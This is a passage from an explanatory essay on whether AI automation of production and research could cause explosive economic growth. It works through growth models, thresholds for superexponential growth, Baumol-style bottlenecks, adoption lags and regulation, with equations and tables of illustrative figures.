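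In Solow's model, only better technology can keep output per person growing, and the model does not explain where that technology comes from. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined likewise assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so they cannot show whether AI would change that rate.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so output is proportional to capital:

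Y = K / v

The capital–output ratio v is the value of the capital stock measured in years of output. Capital and output both grow at the rate

g = s/v − δ

and nothing in this equation makes growth slow down. With 25 percent saving, a ratio of 3 and 5 percent depreciation, output grows by 3.3 percent a year, as capital did at the start of the previous example. It now does so indefinitely and without any new inventions. That is a true growth effect, but the rate is barely above today's. With 40 percent saving and a ratio of 1, growth is 35 percent a year.

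| Capital–output ratio | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 75% |

Full automation of production therefore need not bring explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek expect it to raise growth dramatically unless people save almost nothing or machines copy themselves slowly. At a ratio of 3, machines copy themselves slowly. Much of today's capital consists of houses, roads and offices, which take many years to produce as much as they cost. A robot workforce might need far fewer of these. But machines that pay for themselves quickly often wear out or become obsolete quickly. If they lasted about five years instead of twenty, depreciation would be 20 percent a year, and the 35 percent growth rate in the table would fall to 20 percent.

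Automation could also raise the saving rate by shifting income from people who live mainly on wages to people who live on income from capital, who save more. But it could lower the rate too, because a higher return lets people reach the same wealth with less saving. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines also keep improving, then under standard assumptions about savers, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

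Such improvement lowers v and so raises the growth rate each year. If growth starts at 3.3 percent and machines become 2 percent more productive each year, growth reaches 11.7 percent after 35 years and passes 30 percent after more than 70 years. Growth is superexponential from the start, but most people alive then would not live to see it become explosive.

Land and natural resources slow the process further, because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land and natural resources earn 5 percent of all income and machines earn the rest. Long-run growth is then twenty times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent. The economy would approach that rate very slowly. With a starting capital–output ratio of 3 and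 a saving rate of 25 percent, growth would be about 4 percent at first and about 8 percent after 55 years.

Growth can also speed up if machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods still require human labor. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines and people produce consumer goods according to a Cobb-Douglas function, with exponent α on machines and 1 − α on labor. If the stock of machines grew by 35 percent a year and α were 0.4, consumption would grow by about 13 percent a year.

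Full automation can eventually arrive even if robots never become cheaper. If the cost of building a robot that can do all human work stays the same while technical progress keeps raising wages, at some point hiring a person will cost more than building the robot. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, but it makes it unlikely that an economy that keeps growing and knows how to build such a robot will rely on human labour permanently.

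### Machines that replace researchers

Charles Jones proposed an equation for technical progress in 1995 that remains the standard starting point. It belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas drive growth but become harder to find:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive because progress uses up the easier discoveries. For technology to grow at a constant rate, rising effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which requires

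growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research: how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research effort and its results across industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially nearly everywhere, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), The Register's report on the working paper. This means effort must grow by 5.5 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek take from these results an estimate of about one third for the returns to research, so 5.5 percent annual growth in effort yields about 1.8 percent annual growth in technology.

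Computer chips show both that ideas have become harder to find and that the returns to research vary widely. Doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than twenty times in the same period. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with about five doublings of chip density, a return fifteen times that for the whole economy. The true return may be lower, since chipmakers also benefited from discoveries in other industries.

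If only people do research, returns of one third mean that technology can grow in the long run at only a third of the rate of population growth, because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Technology would grow by 0.3 percent a year if the population grew by 0.9 percent, and its growth would eventually fall to zero if the population stayed constant. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

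If machines can do research, output can be turned into research effort. Suppose that people still do the work of production, so output is roughly proportional to A × L, and that machines take over research and their number grows with output. Replacing R with A × L in Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

If λ is greater than β, better technology raises its own growth rate, and growth becomes superexponential. If λ is smaller, as returns of one third imply, the loop only slows the decline in that rate. Automating every research job would then raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing by 0.9 percent a year, that is an increase from 0.3 to 0.45 percent a year.

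The effect during the transition could be far larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. If research effort rose a hundredfold and then went back to growing at its old pace, then with returns of one third, technology would eventually be 4.6 times as advanced as otherwise. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add nearly eight percentage points to annual growth. It would still be a level effect unless researchers used those years to work out how to automate production too, a possibility Trammell and Korinek raise.

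Estimates based on human researchers may also understate the returns to automated research. When a country expands its research workforce, the new researchers are on average less able than the existing ones, whereas an AI company can copy its best system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this decline in ability raises the returns from one third to three fifths. Larger investments in AI can also pay for larger systems as well as more of them. Human researchers can share their thoughts only by talking and writing, but a single large system might combine ideas that no human brain could hold at once.

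Research may instead be limited by how much of the work people or machines can do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that Jones's equation allows technology to advance at any speed if enough researchers work at once. But no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools such as simulators and systems for coordinating AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell suggests measuring this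 limit by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Until someone does, the usual estimates of returns are of little use for predicting growth in an economy with a billion virtual researchers.

Research also needs information that only economic activity generates, such as how a drug works in patients or how a machine fails in use. If that information accumulates no faster than output, a lack of it may slow virtual researchers down. Faster discovery could also weaken the incentive to innovate. A company invests in a new product because it expects some years of profit before a rival replaces it, and those years shrink as discoveries speed up. In some models that Trammell and Korinek review, this keeps growth from accelerating even when research requires only capital.

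### Combining the loops

For most of history, more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson's 2021 report argued that advanced AI could restart this loop, with AI systems taking the place of people. It also found that many models built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

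Suppose machines do all research, while production follows Solow's formula and still needs people. Extra output also pays for new machines, so a 1 percent rise in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1−α) percent, where α is the exponent on capital. The loop then makes growth superexponential if the returns to research exceed 1 − α, or 0.6 when α is 0.4. The economy-wide estimate of one third is below this threshold, and the corrected estimate of three fifths equals it. If machines also did all the work of production, α would rise to 1 and any positive returns would be enough.

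Partial automation is harder to assess because research in one field helps others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into software, chips and everything else, and lets AI do some share of the work in each field and in production. AI labour, the work that AI systems can do, depends on how many chips society buys, how good they are and how efficiently software uses them. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of output (which pays for the chips), chip quality and software efficiency.

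The strength of the loop can be found by supposing that AI labour grows by 1 percent and following the effects:

- AI does a share fS of software research, so research effort there grows by fS percent. The returns to software research are about 1, so software efficiency also rises by fS percent.
- AI does a share fH of chip research, where the returns are about 5. Chip quality rises by 5 × fH percent.
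- AI does a share fA of general research, where the returns are about one third. Technology rises by about 0.32 × fA percent, and output by 0.53 × fA percent once capital has caught up.
- AI does a share fY of the production tasks that workers used to do. If labour's share of income is 0.6, output rises by 0.6 × fY percent at first and by fY percent once capital has caught up.

A 1 percent rise in AI labour thus causes a further rise, in percent, of

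fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA

This sum is the strength of the loop. If it exceeds 1, each round of growth causes a larger one and growth is superexponential. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink toward zero.

If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.53 × f, which exceeds 1 when f is greater than 1/7.53, or about 13 percent. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the sum.

Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their work for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the share of tasks that must be automated to double long-run growth at 8 percent. The formula shows why this is so close to the 13 percent threshold. At 8 percent, the loop's strength is 0.6, so the rounds add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 times the original push. Growth only slightly more than doubles, because human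 workers, whose numbers supply the original push, now do fewer of the tasks. At 12 percent, the multiplier is about ten.

In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of tasks everywhere else. The loop's strength is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or 1.33, and output becomes infinite within six years. With no automation outside software research, the strength is exactly 1, so whether growth accelerates depends on whether the returns to software research are slightly above or below the assumed value.

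### What the threshold depends on

Those returns are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several published estimates and adds a new one. The last two columns below apply these estimates to the simulated case of full software automation and 5 percent elsewhere.

| Evidence on software progress | Returns to research | Range | Loop strength, central estimate | Loop strength, bottom of range |
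|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.22 | 1.40 |

Every central estimate puts the simulated economy above the threshold, but in three of the five cases the bottom of the range puts it below. The 13 percent threshold for equal automation barely depends on software, varying only between 12 and 14 percent across the central estimates. It depends far more on the returns to chip research. If spillovers from other industries explain half of past progress in chips, those returns are 2.5 instead of 5, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. With returns of 1, it rises to 28 percent.

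A threshold of 13 percent also seems hard to reconcile with history, since machines have taken over far more than 13 percent of the work people did in 1800. Part of the explanation is that looms and tractors did no research and did not improve as fast as chips. The other part is that Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means that enough additional output from automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the tasks people do. If the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and cheap AI labour becomes less and less valuable as its supply grows relative to human work. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still become explosive, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

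*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that economic activity generates, so more output leads to more data, and more data to more automation. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. If that share were proportional to 1/t, for instance, halving it would take ten years starting from year 10 and a hundred years starting from year 100. If capital grows along with output, the same loop leads to infinite output in finite time, even when every task is essential. Which result occurs depends on whether the economy can keep building machines quickly enough to use what AI has learned.

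Another weakness of the threshold formula is that it assumes capital grows in proportion to output, which requires heavy investment when growth is fast. If capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, growth of 15 percent a year requires investing 60 percent of output. Growth of 30 percent would require 105 percent, which is more than the economy produces. An economy that saved 25 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year only if it needed about a quarter as much capital per unit of output as it does now. The formula is still useful for judging whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate growth, but it is of little use for predicting how an economy would behave once growth was explosive.

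Recent AI trends also depend on investment that cannot keep growing at its current pace. Davidson and colleagues note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If chip efficiency doubles every 18 months, as under Moore's law, spending on chips must double about once a year for computing power to keep growing that fast. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at just under 2 percent of American GDP. A 2 percent share that doubled every year would reach 100 percent in less than six years. A forecast that extends recent AI progress over six years therefore holds only if output or chip efficiency starts growing much faster within that time.

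Even in an economy well past the threshold, software could improve explosively for some time while GDP grew at a good but not unprecedented rate. Growth in AI labour raises output only through the tasks AI does in production and general research. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in each, output grows by only 0.0765 percent for every 1 percent of growth in AI labour. Doubling AI labour every year would then add a little over five percentage points to annual output growth. To bring growth to 30 percent a year at those shares, AI labour would have to grow more than twentyfold every year.

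When the loop's strength is only slightly above the threshold of 1, the loop itself causes the delay. Davidson and colleagues say output could then take many decades to approach infinity. Ord's warning about blow-up dates applies to this model too.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

All these formulas treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak system equal one strong system. Tadepalli uses an example to show why this is hard to believe. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

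Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but research still waits for the people who do the others. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and does less of each. A self-sustaining acceleration in software, with no new chips or staff, requires that both improve fast enough:

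efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort) > 1

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The more essential each task is, the lower σ is, and the faster AI has to take over tasks from people.

Tadepalli estimates that the cost of running AI models falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, which multiplies efficiency by about 2.5 each year. The number of research staff at leading AI companies grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

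Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts has doubled every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came from more computing power and gets capability returns of 3.45. The calculation assumes that 96 test tasks resemble the work of an AI company, including the long projects that affect the result most.

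In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. A more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

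Returns barely above 1 would also produce little acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, when returns are 1.07, each 1 percent increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by about 0.07 percent. Doubling the growth rate would take about 14 doublings of cumulative research, compared with one if returns were 2.

Ord uses the same distinction to argue that models that track only efficiency, which describe a "labour explosion", give something like a lower bound, because AI developers could also make their systems more intelligent. Tadepalli, by contrast, argues that looking at efficiency alone overstates the chance of an explosion. The two views are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Ord is discussing models in which AI can already do research as well as people can, so any further gain in intelligence would add to the explosion. In Tadepalli's model,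 AI never takes over all research tasks, and progress accelerates only if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

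## Why rapid progress in some tasks may not speed up the whole economy

How much AI can speed up its own development depends partly on the research tasks it still leaves to people. In the wider economy, the tasks left to people might include nursing, rewiring old houses and teaching small children. Many economists who doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth accept that it will become extremely good at other tasks, but they expect the remaining ones to limit total output. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to this point.

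### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, such as many services, expand. To see why, suppose an economy has two sectors, electronics and care, and people spend half their money on each. Output per worker grows by 10 percent a year in electronics and by 1 percent in care. Workers move freely between the sectors and earn the same wage in both, so prices depend on how much labour each product takes. Electronics therefore becomes about 8 percent cheaper relative to care every year.

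How spending responds depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the relative price of electronics falls by 1 percent, people buy about σ percent more of it relative to care. With σ at 0.5, the economy develops like this:

| Year | Price of electronics relative to care (start = 100) | Share of spending on electronics | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 43 | 39% | 4.6% |
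| 20 | 18 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 7.7 | 22% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 11% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

After fifty years, people buy 8.4 times as much electronics per unit of care as they did at the start, but the price of electronics relative to care has fallen to one seventy-first of its starting level, so electronics takes up a smaller share of spending. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending. It has therefore fallen from 5.5 to 2.0 percent, even though neither sector has slowed down, and it continues to fall towards the care sector's growth rate of 1 percent.

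The Baumol effect slows growth only if σ is below 1. If σ were 1, spending would stay evenly split and the economy would grow by 5.5 percent a year indefinitely. If σ were above 1, people would shift spending towards electronics and total growth would climb towards 10 percent.

Computers offer some evidence that rapid progress in some tasks may not speed up the whole economy. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. The data come from 2024, so they miss most of the recent boom in AI data centres, which may have pushed the share up again. Charles Jones notes that computers invert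 matrices extremely quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Automation can work against the Baumol effect by moving tasks from the group with slow productivity growth to the group with fast growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes how the two forces oppose each other. Automating a new task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, but that share falls as the tasks machines already do become cheaper. In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income settles at around a third, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income while doing a shrinking share of the tasks.

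This could explain how two centuries of automation left American growth near 2 percent. But the explanation is incomplete because the simulation includes no technical progress except automation. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines improve too, either growth or capital's share tends to rise over time.

### The weak-links formula

If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the slow ones weak links. A short calculation shows how much the economy gains when some tasks become infinitely productive while the others stay as they are. Write total output Y as

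Y^r = a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …, with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where each X is the quantity of one task and each a is its importance. Because σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task's term shrinks as its quantity grows and vanishes when the quantity becomes infinite. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. If tasks with a combined cost share s become infinitely productive, the sum therefore falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Solving for Y gives

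new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and to all the cognitive work that a remote worker could do on a computer. They estimate that this work makes up a third of GDP, or half of all labour income. They also consider a future in which machines do 95 percent of all tasks and never become able to do the rest. The last row below assumes that all tasks cost the same at the start.

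| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 × | 1.02 × | 1.06 × |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.2 × | 1.5 × | 3.4 × |
| 95 percent of tasks | 3.6 × | 20 × | 8,000 × |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise it by about a fifth. Even automating 95 percent of tasks would give only a one-time, 3.6-fold increase in output. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

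These are one-time gains in the level of output, but they can be large enough to look temporarily like a lasting rise in the growth rate. If the 3.6-fold gain arrived over twenty years in an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, annual growth over that period would be 9.8 percent. If the gain from cognitive work arrived over ten years, annual growth would be 4.8 percent with σ at 0.3, 7.3 percent at 0.5 and 16 percent at 0.75.

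### What happens to the people whose work disappears

The formula leaves the quantity of every other task unchanged, which means the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead assume that all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the workers and machines already there. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and machines as before, so the gain is larger by that factor and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ).

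The gains from automation are much larger when workers and machines can move between tasks. With σ at 0.3, this movement raises the gain from automating cognitive work from 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold, and the gain from automating 95 percent of tasks from 3.6-fold to 72-fold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own example, where machines do 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold with this movement and would rise tenfold without it.

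Retraining an accountant as a nurse takes years, and some accountants will never become good nurses, so the smaller gains are the better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to what might happen over several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against taking infinite productivity literally. If AI added nine times as much work as people now do on every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far too few to add that much work.

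### How essential is each task?

All the results of these calculations are sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, including a survey of the literature that favours an average of 0.3, one recent paper that finds about 0.4 to 0.5 and another that finds 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms also hand over whole tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes labour and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

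Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. By the first formula, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output 1.4-fold at the bottom of that range and about 15-fold at the top. Two careful economists who agree about AI's future capabilities could therefore still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of its effect on GDP.

Optimists can also argue that σ will rise as firms reorganise production. Today a house needs many hours of an electrician's work on site, even if the architect's drawings become very cheap. If electricians became scarce and factory robots became cheap, builders could order walls with the wiring already inside. A study of how firms adjust to small changes in wages would miss such redesigns, because nobody makes them for a small saving.

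The history of computers is some evidence against this argument, because offices have had half a century to reorganise around cheap computing, yet computers' share of income fell after 2000. But AI might be able to plan the reorganisation and do much of the work it creates, which earlier computers could not.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti model each industry as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm hands a task over once machines can do it more cheaply. At the moment of the switch the two costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving quickly and people do not. This leads to a simple equation:

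TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth is the part of total factor productivity (TFP) growth that doesn't come from machines improving faster than people. It includes people getting better at the same tasks. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and that baseline growth was at most −0.1 percent a year. Faster improvement in machines would then account for essentially all TFP growth. They ask readers to compare how well a graduate of 1950 and a graduate of today could invert matrices or write essays without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better.

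To get these figures, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. They estimated it with Deep Research, an OpenAI chatbot tool that compiles long reports from online sources. The chatbot listed at least a hundred essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how much of each task machines did in years about a decade apart. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, which means people lost about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks to machines each year.

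Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace but take on no new tasks. The Baumol effect would have made the tasks they already did ever cheaper and less important, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower.

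That figure is uncertain. If σ is 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen. The chatbot's data are a larger problem. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as the chatbot estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, baseline growth rises to 1.1 percent, and automation explains almost nothing.

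Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its errors. The February version of their paper put a similar gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). By late March, the lower limit across industries had fallen to 3 points.

### Two simulated futures

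To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and both production and research speed up as a result. They set σ at 0.3 and the returns to research at one third, the economy-wide estimate from the previous section.

In one simulation, AI continues the past pattern of automation and machines keep their advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth in output per person then rises slowly from 2.0 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

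Jones and Tonetti run this simulation three times with different assumptions about the last tasks. If machines eventually learn all of them, growth ultimately becomes explosive. If machines learn all but 3 percent, growth ultimately falls to about 0.5 percent a year. If machines come ever closer to learning all of them without getting there, growth ultimately becomes very fast but stays finite. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so if history does continue, nobody will be able to tell from this century's growth data whether some work will always need people.

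In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

The calendar dates in this simulation already look too early. It begins around 2020, and growth per person in advanced economies has been far below 4.2 percent since then, apart from the rebound after the pandemic. A safer reading is that the explosion comes about forty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. If that started in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

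The two futures differ so much because only one crosses the threshold for superexponential growth. In this model, that happens when machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate of 1.7 percent is just below the threshold, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent is well above it. The slow simulation therefore describes a world in which AI hardly changes the pace of automation, and a modest increase in that pace would eventually lead to superexponential growth.

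### Outrunning the bottlenecks

Weak links limit what the economy gains from a fixed set of automated tasks. They are a much weaker brake if the set keeps growing. Suppose that machines are so plentiful that human work is the only constraint, and that workers move freely to the tasks that remain. If machines take over a fraction x of those tasks each year, output per person grows from this source at a rate of about

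x / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3, output grows 2.7-fold each time the number of tasks left to people halves. Even if σ were zero, so that the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, each halving would double output, because twice as many people would be available for each remaining task.

With σ at 0.3, growth of 10 percent a year requires machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks annually, four times the historical rate. Growth of 30 percent requires about 18 percent. At 7 percent a year, the share of all tasks that people do would fall from 19 percent, the chatbot's figure for 2023, to under 7 percent fifteen years later.

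Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that explosive growth remains possible if automation is fast enough, even when tasks that are hard to automate hold back the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's simulations give a similar result. In them, growth exceeds 30 percent a year only once machines do roughly 50 to 70 percent of the tasks that workers do now, but it accelerates well before that, usually even when bottlenecks are much tighter. However, Epoch AI calls the pace of the early acceleration "far too aggressive to be plausible".

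Even if some tasks always require people, automating the others can also allow decades of rapid growth. If people now do 19 percent of tasks and will always do 3 percent, the same arithmetic allows output to rise about 14-fold before it reaches the limit set by the remaining human tasks. Spread over thirty years, that is an extra 9 percent a year. The extra growth would eventually end, but it would be unlike anything on record.

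So the dispute is largely about x. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Charles Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones assumes. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply even faster automation, but they come from software tests, and most of the economy's weak links are outside software.

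Many of the tasks that could hold back growth are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power and so eventually takes over all the work that holds output back. Bara adds the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that walking and handling objects are harder for machines than mathematics. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power per hour as cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines become able to do the physical work 80 years after the cognitive work.

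That delay depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, the delay in Bara's example would be about 14 years. Neither estimate of the delay includes the time needed to design robots and build them in large numbers. In Bara's model, if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people keep a lasting share of income however much computing power there is.

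### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding and agree that nothing in growth theory rules such growth out. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their case is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

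- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

These conditions are far from independent, since an AI system that could automate research would also be better at automating everything else. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance that they all hold. Five independent conditions, each as likely as not, would all hold only 3 percent of the time. The last condition may not be necessary, because full automation of production with cheap enough machines can bring double-digit growth without new inventions, but such growth would be hard to reach without fast automation.

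### Slow adoption and regulation

Firms take time to change how they work. Markus' Academy (2026), a Princeton webinar series, summarises a talk in which the economist Nicholas Bloom described a survey of 6,000 executives. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but executives spent only an hour and a half a week with it on average, and it had had little effect on productivity or employment over three years. The executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, a poll of economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT comments that applications take time to perfect and then more time to spread through complex organisations.

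Slow adoption lowers the growth rate without reducing the eventual gain. A 1.5-fold rise in output adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth if firms take ten years to adopt the technology, and 1.4 points if they take thirty. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against double-digit growth by 2040, but it does little to rule out a much richer world in 2080. Adoption may also be getting slower. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, cites research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates suggesting that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest.

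Regulation, one of nine counterarguments reviewed by Erdil and Besiroglu, could slow adoption further. Others include shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and a preference for human-made goods. Erdil and Besiroglu find none decisive and criticize many for lacking numbers.

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, use copyright law to deny developers data, or forbid AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals. If a supervision rule reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, it would limit the economy as much as if machines were unable to do those tasks.

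Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. No earlier technology had the potential to multiply output tenfold, so governments would face enormous pressure to allow it, including from military rivalry. Training a capable system also gets cheaper as software improves, so a ban would need ever more surveillance to work. They point to England, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers and machines abroad anyway, and Parliament had repealed the laws by the 1840s.

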